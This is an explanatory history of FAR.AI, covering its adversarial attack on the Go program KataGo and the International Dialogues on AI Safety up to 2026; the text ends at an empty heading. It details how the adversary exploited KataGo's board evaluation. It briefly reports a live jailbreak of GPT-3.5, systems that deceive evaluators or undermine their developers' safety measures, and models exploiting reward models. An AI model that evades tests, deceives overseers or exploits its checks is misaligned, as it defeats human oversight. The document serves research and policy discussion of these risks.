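# FAR.AI's move from technical robustness research into AI safety diplomacy

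## FAR.AI's beginnings as a technical research group, 2022 to early 2023

FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on making advanced AI systems safe and secure. Adam Gleave, a computer scientist, co-founded it in 2022 and runs it. Most of its work is technical. Its researchers attack AI systems to find weaknesses, test defences and publish what they learn. In October 2023 it also organised the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of senior scientists from China and the West. Such meetings are a form of Track II diplomacy. Unlike official talks, known as Track I, these are between influential people from different countries who do not speak for their governments.

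A machine-learning group is an unusual host for Track II talks. Foreign-policy institutes and universities organise most of them, relying on their standing with both sides and on contacts close to government. A young research group has engineers, computers and papers instead. FAR.AI's first public plans did not mention diplomacy.

### A technical team as a service

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, which introduced itself in July 2022 in a hiring post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its four leaders were Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University; Gleave and Scott Emmons, doctoral candidates at UC Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral candidate at Columbia. They aimed to reduce existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that it destroys humanity or its future. They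 had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field.

The founders' solution was "a technical team as a service". The phrase came from a comparison with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an older charity that handles operations for university research groups. BERI hired people mainly when a partner asked for them, whereas the new group would recruit, train and manage its own engineers and assign them to other researchers' projects. It would also be more selective than BERI, choosing the agendas its founders thought most promising if demand exceeded supply. The service was free at first. Its first users were the four founders, and trial collaborations were under way with David Krueger's lab at Cambridge and Jacob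 Steinhardt's at Berkeley.

New engineers would begin on one of three topics. The first was reward and imitation learning, where they would write reliable versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback. The second was language models, particularly how to train them on feedback written in ordinary language. The third was adversarial robustness, for which the founders had already named a target, the Go program KataGo. The founders planned no policy work or international contacts. The closest they came was a general request for ideas about other ways the group could be useful.

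The group was also not yet a charity in its own right. It relied on fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. According to an early advertisement for an *Operations Manager*, the sponsor was the Players Philanthropy Fund, a US charity, and the new manager would submit invoices to it. FAR.AI could not hire directly under this arrangement, so the manager would work as a contractor, with a chance of becoming an employee once the group was independent. FAR.AI then had the equivalent of six full-time staff and thought it could grow at least tenfold. By 2024 it was itself the fiscal sponsor of the Safe AI Forum, the team that ran the dialogues, according to its *2024 Year in Review* (2024).

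Of the founders, Gleave had the connections most relevant to the later partnerships. Gleave's CV lists a Berkeley doctorate from 2017 to 2022 under Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the KataGo paper and helped convene the first dialogue. It also lists two internships at the AI company DeepMind, in 2019 with Jan Leike and in 2021 with Geoffrey Irving, both well-known safety researchers. Gleave also helped organise the 2022 and 2023 workshops of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre. The CV lists no foreign policy job, but these research contacts gave Gleave easy access to Russell, a senior scientist with an international reputation.

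### The attack on KataGo

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail. It differs from skill, which researchers usually measure as average performance on typical inputs. An image classifier can label photographs about as well as a person and still mislabel one after someone adds static too faint for people to notice. Many researchers expected such weaknesses to fade as systems became more capable.

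Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that expectation on KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It played far better than any human, and because every game of Go has an opponent trying to win, learning to play should also have prepared it for attacks.

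In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each side is to win. The search then explores possible continuations, and the program's strength depends largely on how much it searches per move, measured in "visits". KataGo learned by playing a very large number of games against itself, a method called self-play.

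Wang and colleagues changed this training method. They froze KataGo so that it could no longer learn, and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. This required a running copy of KataGo but no access to the network's weights, and during a game the adversary could only place stones or pass. Because it began by playing at random, it would have learned little from losing to a competent opponent, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo, saved partway through training. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it up, first to stronger versions and then to deeper search.

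The first successful adversary won on something close to a technicality. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because two humans would have scored those games as wins for KataGo. The team hard-coded a rule against such passes into KataGo. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games of a rematch, and the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program.

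This second adversary exposed a flaw in how KataGo evaluates the board. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not take them. Its estimate of its winning chances stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

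| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | original | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Fifty games is a small sample, so the last two percentages are rough, but it is clear that more search helps KataGo without stopping the adversary from beating it. The adversary used only 600 visits, and training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

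The adversary is still a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at the game, beat it comfortably, according to the records on the project's *Human games* page. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to a novice. This is the best evidence that the researchers had found a specific weakness in KataGo and had not simply trained a better player.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* gave the score as 14 wins in 15 games. Press reports emphasised that he was an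 amateur, though Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* placed him one level below the top amateur rank. The adversary was trained only on KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players would struggle to win one game in a hundred.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

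KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the encirclement was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI study that Gleave co-authored, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first defence was the developers' own method, which by then had run for much longer. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another used an unrelated trick to beat the December 2023 network 91 per cent of the time at 512 visits. In that trick, KataGo gives away two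 stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing in time.

For the second defence, the team spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the hardened KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence still helped, since it made attacks require more computation and made some of them fail against deeper search.

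The third defence targeted a suspected cause of the weakness, KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a ring that spans half the board. The team trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which relates distant points directly. It lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted adversary at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

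One encouraging result was that defending against any fixed attack required few resources, although attackers that could adapt were harder to stop. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's success from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. Their result suggests that network design does matter somewhat, contrary to what the vision-transformer experiment implied. But they measured it on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, which is a fixed attack, so it doesn't show how well the design would resist an attacker that adapts.

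The newest KataGo network in FAR.AI's study dates from May 2024, so it is uncertain how the current one would fare against a newly trained adversary. KataGo remains formidable in normal play. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. In *Go Lives*, Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, said that KataGo's enthusiasts still collect positions it misreads and train it on them. David Wu, who created KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in July 2024 that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

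### What FAR.AI concluded from it

FAR.AI drew its main lessons early, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023). Its researchers started from the claim that every current system doing a non-trivial task is open to attack, and that KataGo shows capability alone will not fix this. Most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system rely on a second, helper system to train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings and then scores the main system's behaviour in place of a person. Training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well, so if the helper has blind spots like KataGo's, the main system may learn to exploit them instead of doing what people wanted.

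They rate this danger as high for methods in which the helper supplies the training signal, and lower for methods in which the main system only imitates human examples or the helper only inspects the finished product. They give a 20 per cent chance that someone solves robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45 per cent chance that it happens afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that it never happens. By "solved" they mean only that attackers can no longer practically cause a catastrophe.

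The argument is plausible, but one half is better supported than the other. The Go experiments show that a system can be both superhuman and fragile. It is an extrapolation to say that reward models for far more capable systems will fail in the same way, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The FAR.AI researchers also considered the objection that such failures look like incompetence, which would suggest that dangerous AI is a long way off. They partly agreed, but replied that they worried less about the system being fooled than about a capable, misaligned system exploiting its weaknesses.

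The researchers discussed international coordination only as speculation about a scenario in which nobody ever solves robustness. AI systems might then deter one another, as nuclear powers do, or reach something like an arms-control pact among themselves. Rival developers might also join forces to build a single system, and here the researchers cited the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under the United Nations. They did not recommend pursuing such an agreement. They proposed measuring how robustness changes as systems grow, improving training methods and, their preferred option, designing alignment techniques that still work when some components fail. FAR.AI's case for bringing Chinese and Western scientists together must therefore rest on something other than its robustness findings. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, Gleave and colleagues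 again gave only technical advice, recommending against using AI in security-critical settings for the time being and calling for adversarial testing before any high-stakes deployment.

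## Field-building and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, 2023

In 2023 FAR.AI began field-building alongside its research. Field-building is work meant to bring more people and institutions into AI safety, such as workshops, shared offices and grants. FAR.AI counted its first meeting of Chinese and Western scientists as part of this work.

### A workshop and a shared office

The workshop series that FAR.AI later became known for began under other organisers. On 27 and 28 February 2023, 80 machine-learning researchers met in San Francisco to discuss AI alignment. The organisers came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University, according to *Alignment workshop talks*, the post that released the recordings. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened the meeting with a talk on the possibility of artificial general intelligence, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano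 spoke about how misaligned systems could take over. FAR.AI hosted a follow-up in December, and its website now presents the February meeting, under the name *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, as the first of the series.

In March FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley for people working on AI safety. About 30 people were using it by October, when Ben Goldhaber invited applications in *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023), and about 40 by December. Its users included FAR.AI's staff, the research group AI Impacts, the training programme MATS and several independent researchers. Members got desks, meals and a weekly seminar. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $280,000 grant for the office, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

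Goldhaber called the office "an investment in operations and coordination", reasoning that researchers get more done in a well-run environment. Like the engineering team the founders had offered in 2022, the office gave small research projects something they struggle to arrange themselves.

### The meeting at Ditchley Park

In October scientists from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and continental Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell had supervised Gleave's doctorate. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry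 Research.

In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, FAR.AI wrote that it "organized and facilitated" the meeting. Its partners were Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which published the joint statement and a press release, and the Ditchley Foundation, which is based at Ditchley Park and aims to bring people together for frank conversations across political divides.

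FAR.AI developed the event with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI's page on the dialogues. Heide was then studying China's AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and had earlier worked on Chinese technology policy at three other organisations, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. He was also the press contact for the dialogue, at a FAR.AI address. So FAR.AI could supply the organisation and the technical contacts while Heide supplied knowledge of China.

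FAR.AI's date for the event, 31 October, is the date of the statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), issued that day, places the meeting "earlier this month".

Nineteen people signed the statement. Four held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Thirteen worked in the United States, Britain or Canada, mostly at universities. They included Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Sana Khareghani, who had run the British government's Office for AI. Gleave and Heide also signed. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although much of the statement was about what leading developers should do.

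The signatories described two main dangers. People could misuse AI, for instance to spread misinformation or, perhaps soon, to help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Future systems might also escape human control altogether. They wrote that these and other risks together meant AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades.

The signatories asked governments to require registration of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of the most advanced developers. Those developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, plans for managing the risks and predictions of how their systems would behave in tests and after release. The signatories asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and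 development budgets on safety, and public funders to support academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The most demanding proposal was to set red lines, things that AI systems should never do or be built to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Before releasing a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross any red line. For the most advanced systems, they would also have to do this during training. The statement did not specify the red lines, and participants did not propose a list until the second dialogue, in Beijing.

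Ordinary play had not revealed KataGo's flaw, which shows how hard it would be to give regulators that assurance. The part of the statement closest to FAR.AI's expertise was a brief call, in a paragraph on the research still needed, for systems to be robust against malicious actors and rare failures.

The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In English, the signatories believed that AI "may pose" an existential risk, whereas the Chinese verb means "will pose". The Chinese version also explicitly requires developers to obtain the regulator's approval, while in the English they are asked to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". Even "will pose a risk" describes something uncertain, but the differences suggest that the Chinese signatories had not insisted on softer language for readers at home.

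Some of the proposals were already circulating. In the same weeks, 24 authors, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which also called for model registration and for spending a third of research budgets on safety and ethics. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, discussed both texts in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. It noted that China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, though these rules did not focus on the dangers of the most advanced systems. It expected the standing of the Chinese conveners to make the proposals more appealing in China.

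The statement came out the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The timing suited one of the dialogue's stated aims, which was to inform talks between governments. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology to the summit and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which called for continued international dialogue on AI. China's participation should not be credited to the scientists, because President Xi Jinping had already announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, which said that AI should always remain under human control. The dialogue's more distinctive contribution was to get well-known scientists from both sides to endorse specific, fairly strict rules.

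### How FAR.AI explained the new work

FAR.AI's largest event of the year was the New Orleans Alignment Workshop on 10 and 11 December, just before NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It drew 149 participants from AI companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). Open Philanthropy had recommended $166,500 for the workshop, according to Good Ventures. Most of the programme was technical. Zico Kolter, for example, demonstrated live how to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and get instructions for hotwiring a car.

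The programme also overlapped with the discussions at Ditchley Park. Bengio gave the keynote and called for globally coordinated governance of AI. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto who had signed the October statement, proposed a national registry of AI systems in a talk on building an "off switch". Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist and another signatory, spoke in San Francisco and again in New Orleans. FAR.AI drew on many of the same people for its workshops and the dialogue, which helps explain how a young technical group could organise a Track II meeting.

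That month Gleave (2023) published *What's new at FAR AI*, a review of the organisation's progress since its founding, on the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 academic papers. FAR.Labs had about 40 members, and FAR.AI's events had reached more than 160 machine-learning researchers.

The last figure probably leaves out the San Francisco workshop, because the 80 people there and the 149 in New Orleans add up to far more than 160. New Orleans and Ditchley Park together come much closer to it. FAR.AI also revised the post after first publishing it. The version on its website, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), is dated 1 December but refers to the New Orleans workshop in the past tense. On either count, the dialogue accounted for a small share of the people FAR.AI reached that year.

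Gleave divided FAR.AI's work into research, the shared office and field-building, and put the dialogue under field-building with the New Orleans workshop. The justification for field-building was that AI safety was still small compared with the problem. FAR.AI's research and office could make existing researchers more productive, but reducing the risk would require "not just more productive contributors, but also more contributors".

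This is a reasonable argument for workshops but a much weaker one for diplomacy. A machine-learning researcher who comes to a workshop in New Orleans may start working on alignment. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang might encourage students and colleagues to take up safety research, but FAR.AI could have pursued that goal with a technical workshop in Beijing. The participants at Ditchley Park instead wrote recommendations for governments. Justifying that requires a further claim, for example that countries competing to build advanced AI will neglect safety unless they trust one another to take precautions. FAR.AI said the meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks and lay the foundations for cooperation, but did not explain why it expected an unofficial meeting to achieve this, or why a group of machine-learning engineers should organise one.

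FAR.AI's staffing in December does not suggest a turn towards diplomacy either. Besides its chief executive and chief operating officer, it had five technical staff, three people in operations and one and a half full-time posts in communications. It was recruiting research scientists, research engineers and communications specialists, and hoped to add up to five technical staff within a year. Gleave mentioned no plans to hire policy researchers or China specialists.

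An earlier version of FAR.AI's "About" page presented coordination as a founding aim. This is true only in the loose sense that the founders wanted to connect researchers with engineers. Their 2022 post contained no plan for coordination between countries or rival AI developers. It seems more likely that FAR.AI took up international work when an opportunity arose in 2023 and later described its founding in a way that covered this work. The page, now titled *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, no longer includes the founding story, but FAR.AI still lists global collaboration among its activities.

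Gleave's post did not become an annual series. The EA Forum's *FAR AI* page lists only one post with that title, and FAR.AI published later updates in other forms, including its *2024 Year in Review* and newsletters such as *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (Gleave, 2025).

### The case for safety dialogues

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a fuller argument for such meetings and came out on the same day as the Ditchley Park statement. It is the best available guide to the thinking of Heide, who helped to create the first dialogue, though it is not a statement of FAR.AI's views. The report concentrated on unofficial meetings, mainly of technical experts, that included people from American and Chinese institutions and dealt with catastrophic risks from misaligned AI.

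They expected a dialogue to reduce risk in two ways. It could help influential people understand the dangers better and make better decisions at home, and it could prepare the way for formal cooperation, such as a treaty or an international regulator. They expected most of the influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions afterwards. A public statement could also help by showing that experts on both sides were worried. Each country might hold back on safety measures if it believed the other would not take any, and the statement would make that belief harder to sustain.

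The main precedent was the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain from 1957. Historians credit them with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Guest and colleagues also drew on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drafted safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the meeting.

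Neither precedent fits very well. Few Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash, and the authors counted only 12 of Asilomar's 139 participants as coming from countries that were not American allies. They acknowledged these limits and said they had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. Their case therefore shows that such meetings can matter, but gives little indication of how often they do.

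Much of their practical advice concerned trust. Organisers should avoid funders with a known political slant, since Pugwash lost credibility in the United States by relying on money from a businessman many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Participants could use what they heard but should not reveal who said it. Meals and excursions would help them get to know one another, and translators or shared glossaries would reduce misunderstandings. Above all, the meeting should feel like a joint investigation rather than a negotiation.

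To encourage this, Guest and colleagues recommended putting technical questions on the agenda, because people can more often work out the answers together. They also wanted facilitators to be able to bring in relevant research findings. These recommendations suggest a reason, not given in Gleave's post, for choosing a host like FAR.AI. A foreign-policy institute would know more about diplomacy but would find it harder to lead a discussion of why AI systems fail.

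The Ditchley Park meeting followed some of this advice by including people from several countries and ending with a public statement. But the paper recommended neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and Britain is a close American ally. The paper also warned that inviting experts from third countries could make a meeting feel skewed against China, because most countries with leading AI researchers are allied with the United States. That concern applied here, since only four of the 19 signatories were based at Chinese institutions.

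Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than Americans would, which might leave them less free to speak. They described the Beijing Academy of AI, which HongJiang Zhang chaired, as a quasi-governmental organisation and a leading developer of advanced models. Such links also have an advantage, since participants close to officials are better placed to pass on the group's conclusions.

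Guest and colleagues also considered the risk that participants in a dialogue might spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI. That could speed up progress, put dangerous systems within reach of more people, or make employers unwilling to let their staff attend. Guest and colleagues recommended careful selection of participants and rules against sharing technical details. They thought the added danger was small, because researchers who want to share such ideas can already publish them or present them at conferences. This argument is convincing for academics, who made up most of the signatories at Ditchley Park, but less so for employees of companies that keep their methods secret.

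A dialogue could also harm its participants, because critics at home might accuse them of helping a rival, or officials might think they were conducting foreign policy without permission. This happened to some scientists involved in Pugwash, and President Johnson's administration kept its distance from the conferences for fear of political attacks. The paper recommended that organisers make clear that participants represented only themselves, and invite people with both hawkish and conciliatory views of the other countries. These precautions would help with fair-minded critics, but organisers have little control over how hostile politicians or journalists portray a meeting.

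The hardest problem is that warnings about powerful AI can make people want it more. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe usually means arguing that it will be extremely capable, and listeners may conclude that their own country or company should build it first. Guest and colleagues had seen this reaction, and suggested keeping the discussion on safety and away from military uses, where participants are most likely to think in terms of winning and losing. That would remove one temptation, but participants would still hear how powerful the technology might become.

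## The dialogues from Beijing to London and their influence on governments, 2024 to 2026

After Ditchley Park, Heide and McGurk's Safe AI Forum (SAIF) ran four more dialogues, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. SAIF began as a project of FAR.AI and was independent by the Shanghai meeting.

Each dialogue lasts a few days. SAIF and a local partner invite a few dozen computer scientists and governance experts, who discuss the risks and possible remedies in private before drafting and signing a joint statement. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they then presented it to officials, company executives or other policy figures. The officials do not negotiate the statement, which scientists from both sides have already accepted, and can use as much of it as they like.

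### Red lines in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) co-hosted the second dialogue on 10 and 11 March 2024. Newcomers included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed the statement. Thirteen of the 24 signatories came from Chinese institutions, a much larger share than at Ditchley Park, going by the list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

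The Ditchley Park group had asked for red lines without saying what they were. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing participants proposed five:

- A system should be unable to replicate or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. This also covers building new systems as capable as itself.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
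- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or break the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Most of these rules concern a system's capabilities, which a regulator could in principle test before release. The rule on power-seeking concerns the system's behavior, and whether a system breaks it depends on the undefined word "unduly".

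The signatories repeated the earlier call for model registration and added an unusually strong incentive: a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, reported "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK. The agreement is encouraging, but people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme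 risks from AI are likely to agree that the risks are serious.

### Enforcement in Venice

The third dialogue, in early September 2024, was about how to enforce the red lines. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted it at its building in Venice. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and other policy experts joined the scientists. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the statement, the first employee of a leading American AI developer to do so.

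The participants called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it and states should cooperate on it even while competing elsewhere. They made three proposals.

States would first agree on emergency preparations. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs agreed in advance). Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

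Developers would then have to satisfy a "safety assurance framework". It would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm, and a state could require independent experts to approve the case before further training or release. The participants asked for safety cases because they thought testing alone gave too coarse a picture of what a model might do. They also wanted monitoring after release, and automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions its safety case assumed.

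The last proposal was for global funds to pay for independent research on safety and verification, eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research and development. Verification methods would let a state check the safety claims of a developer or another state without learning its secrets, and might include auditors, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. Verification matters for the rest of the statement because neither the United States nor China is likely to accept burdensome limits if it cannot tell whether the other is keeping to them.

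In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels printed the recommendations in full and called them the "first-ever consensus" between leading scientists of East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits its magazine, *Noema*, so he was praising an event his own institute had hosted. The two earlier dialogues had also ended in joint statements on regulating AI. That July, two months before Venice, several Chinese institutions had already used the phrase "global public good" in a paper whose drafting Xue led.

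### Deception in Shanghai

SAIF held the fourth dialogue from 22 to 25 July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The scientists discussed deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. In 2024 they had treated deception as something to prevent in future systems, but they now gave examples of existing systems that had tried to undermine their developers' safety measures.

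Deception is a particular problem for the scheme that the scientists had drawn up in Venice, because a model that can recognise a test and behave well only during it may appear to be below an early-warning threshold when it is not. The Shanghai signatories asked governments to require rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and monitoring before and after release. They wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that safety would not depend on catching bad behaviour afterwards.

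The scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Two of the signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

### Cyberattacks and biology in London

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Heide had led a delegation to Tsinghua the month before to discuss AI safety with Yao and colleagues. The participants discussed attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using AI. They expected that within a year such people, even with minimal resources, would gain some cyberattack capabilities of the kind only states had possessed. They wrote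 that some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They considered biological attacks a similar but slower-moving danger.

The full text, which appears in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is much more practical than its predecessors. On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. During the delay, trusted defenders would use the model to find and repair vulnerabilities. Developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous capabilities, and the leading AI countries would share information about threats.

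On biology, they proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, which an attacker might use to build a pathogen. They also wanted official oversight graded by risk, like the safety levels for biological laboratories. They wrote that existing safeguards against misuse were "fragile and routinely bypassed" and that developers should harden them against adversarial attacks. This recommendation is closer to FAR.AI's own research than anything else in the IDAIS statements.

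The hardest case was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Because their release cannot be undone, the signatories thought delays were especially important for these models. They also asked developers to remove dangerous biological material from the training data. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and in 2025 Fu had publicly defended such models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect. The London text still allows open-weight release, but with more caution, and does not settle that disagreement.

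In Beijing in 2024, the scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. By 2026 they believed that some systems could already perform operations that had taken specialists weeks, and they focused on controlling access and strengthening defences. The 2026 text does not include the phrase "red lines", and it mentions loss of control, the central worry of the earlier meetings, mainly as a warning about what may come next.

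The narrower subject may also be easier for governments to discuss, because criminals and terrorists threaten both China and the United States, and neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of their systems. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, likewise considered misuse by non-state groups the most promising area for early cooperation. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads.

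The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ slightly. The English says states should "commit to prevention efforts", while the Chinese says they should commit to working together. The English ends by saying that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, but the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The figures are rhetorical in both languages, but the mismatch suggests that nobody checked the translation very closely.

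### Testing the claim of influence

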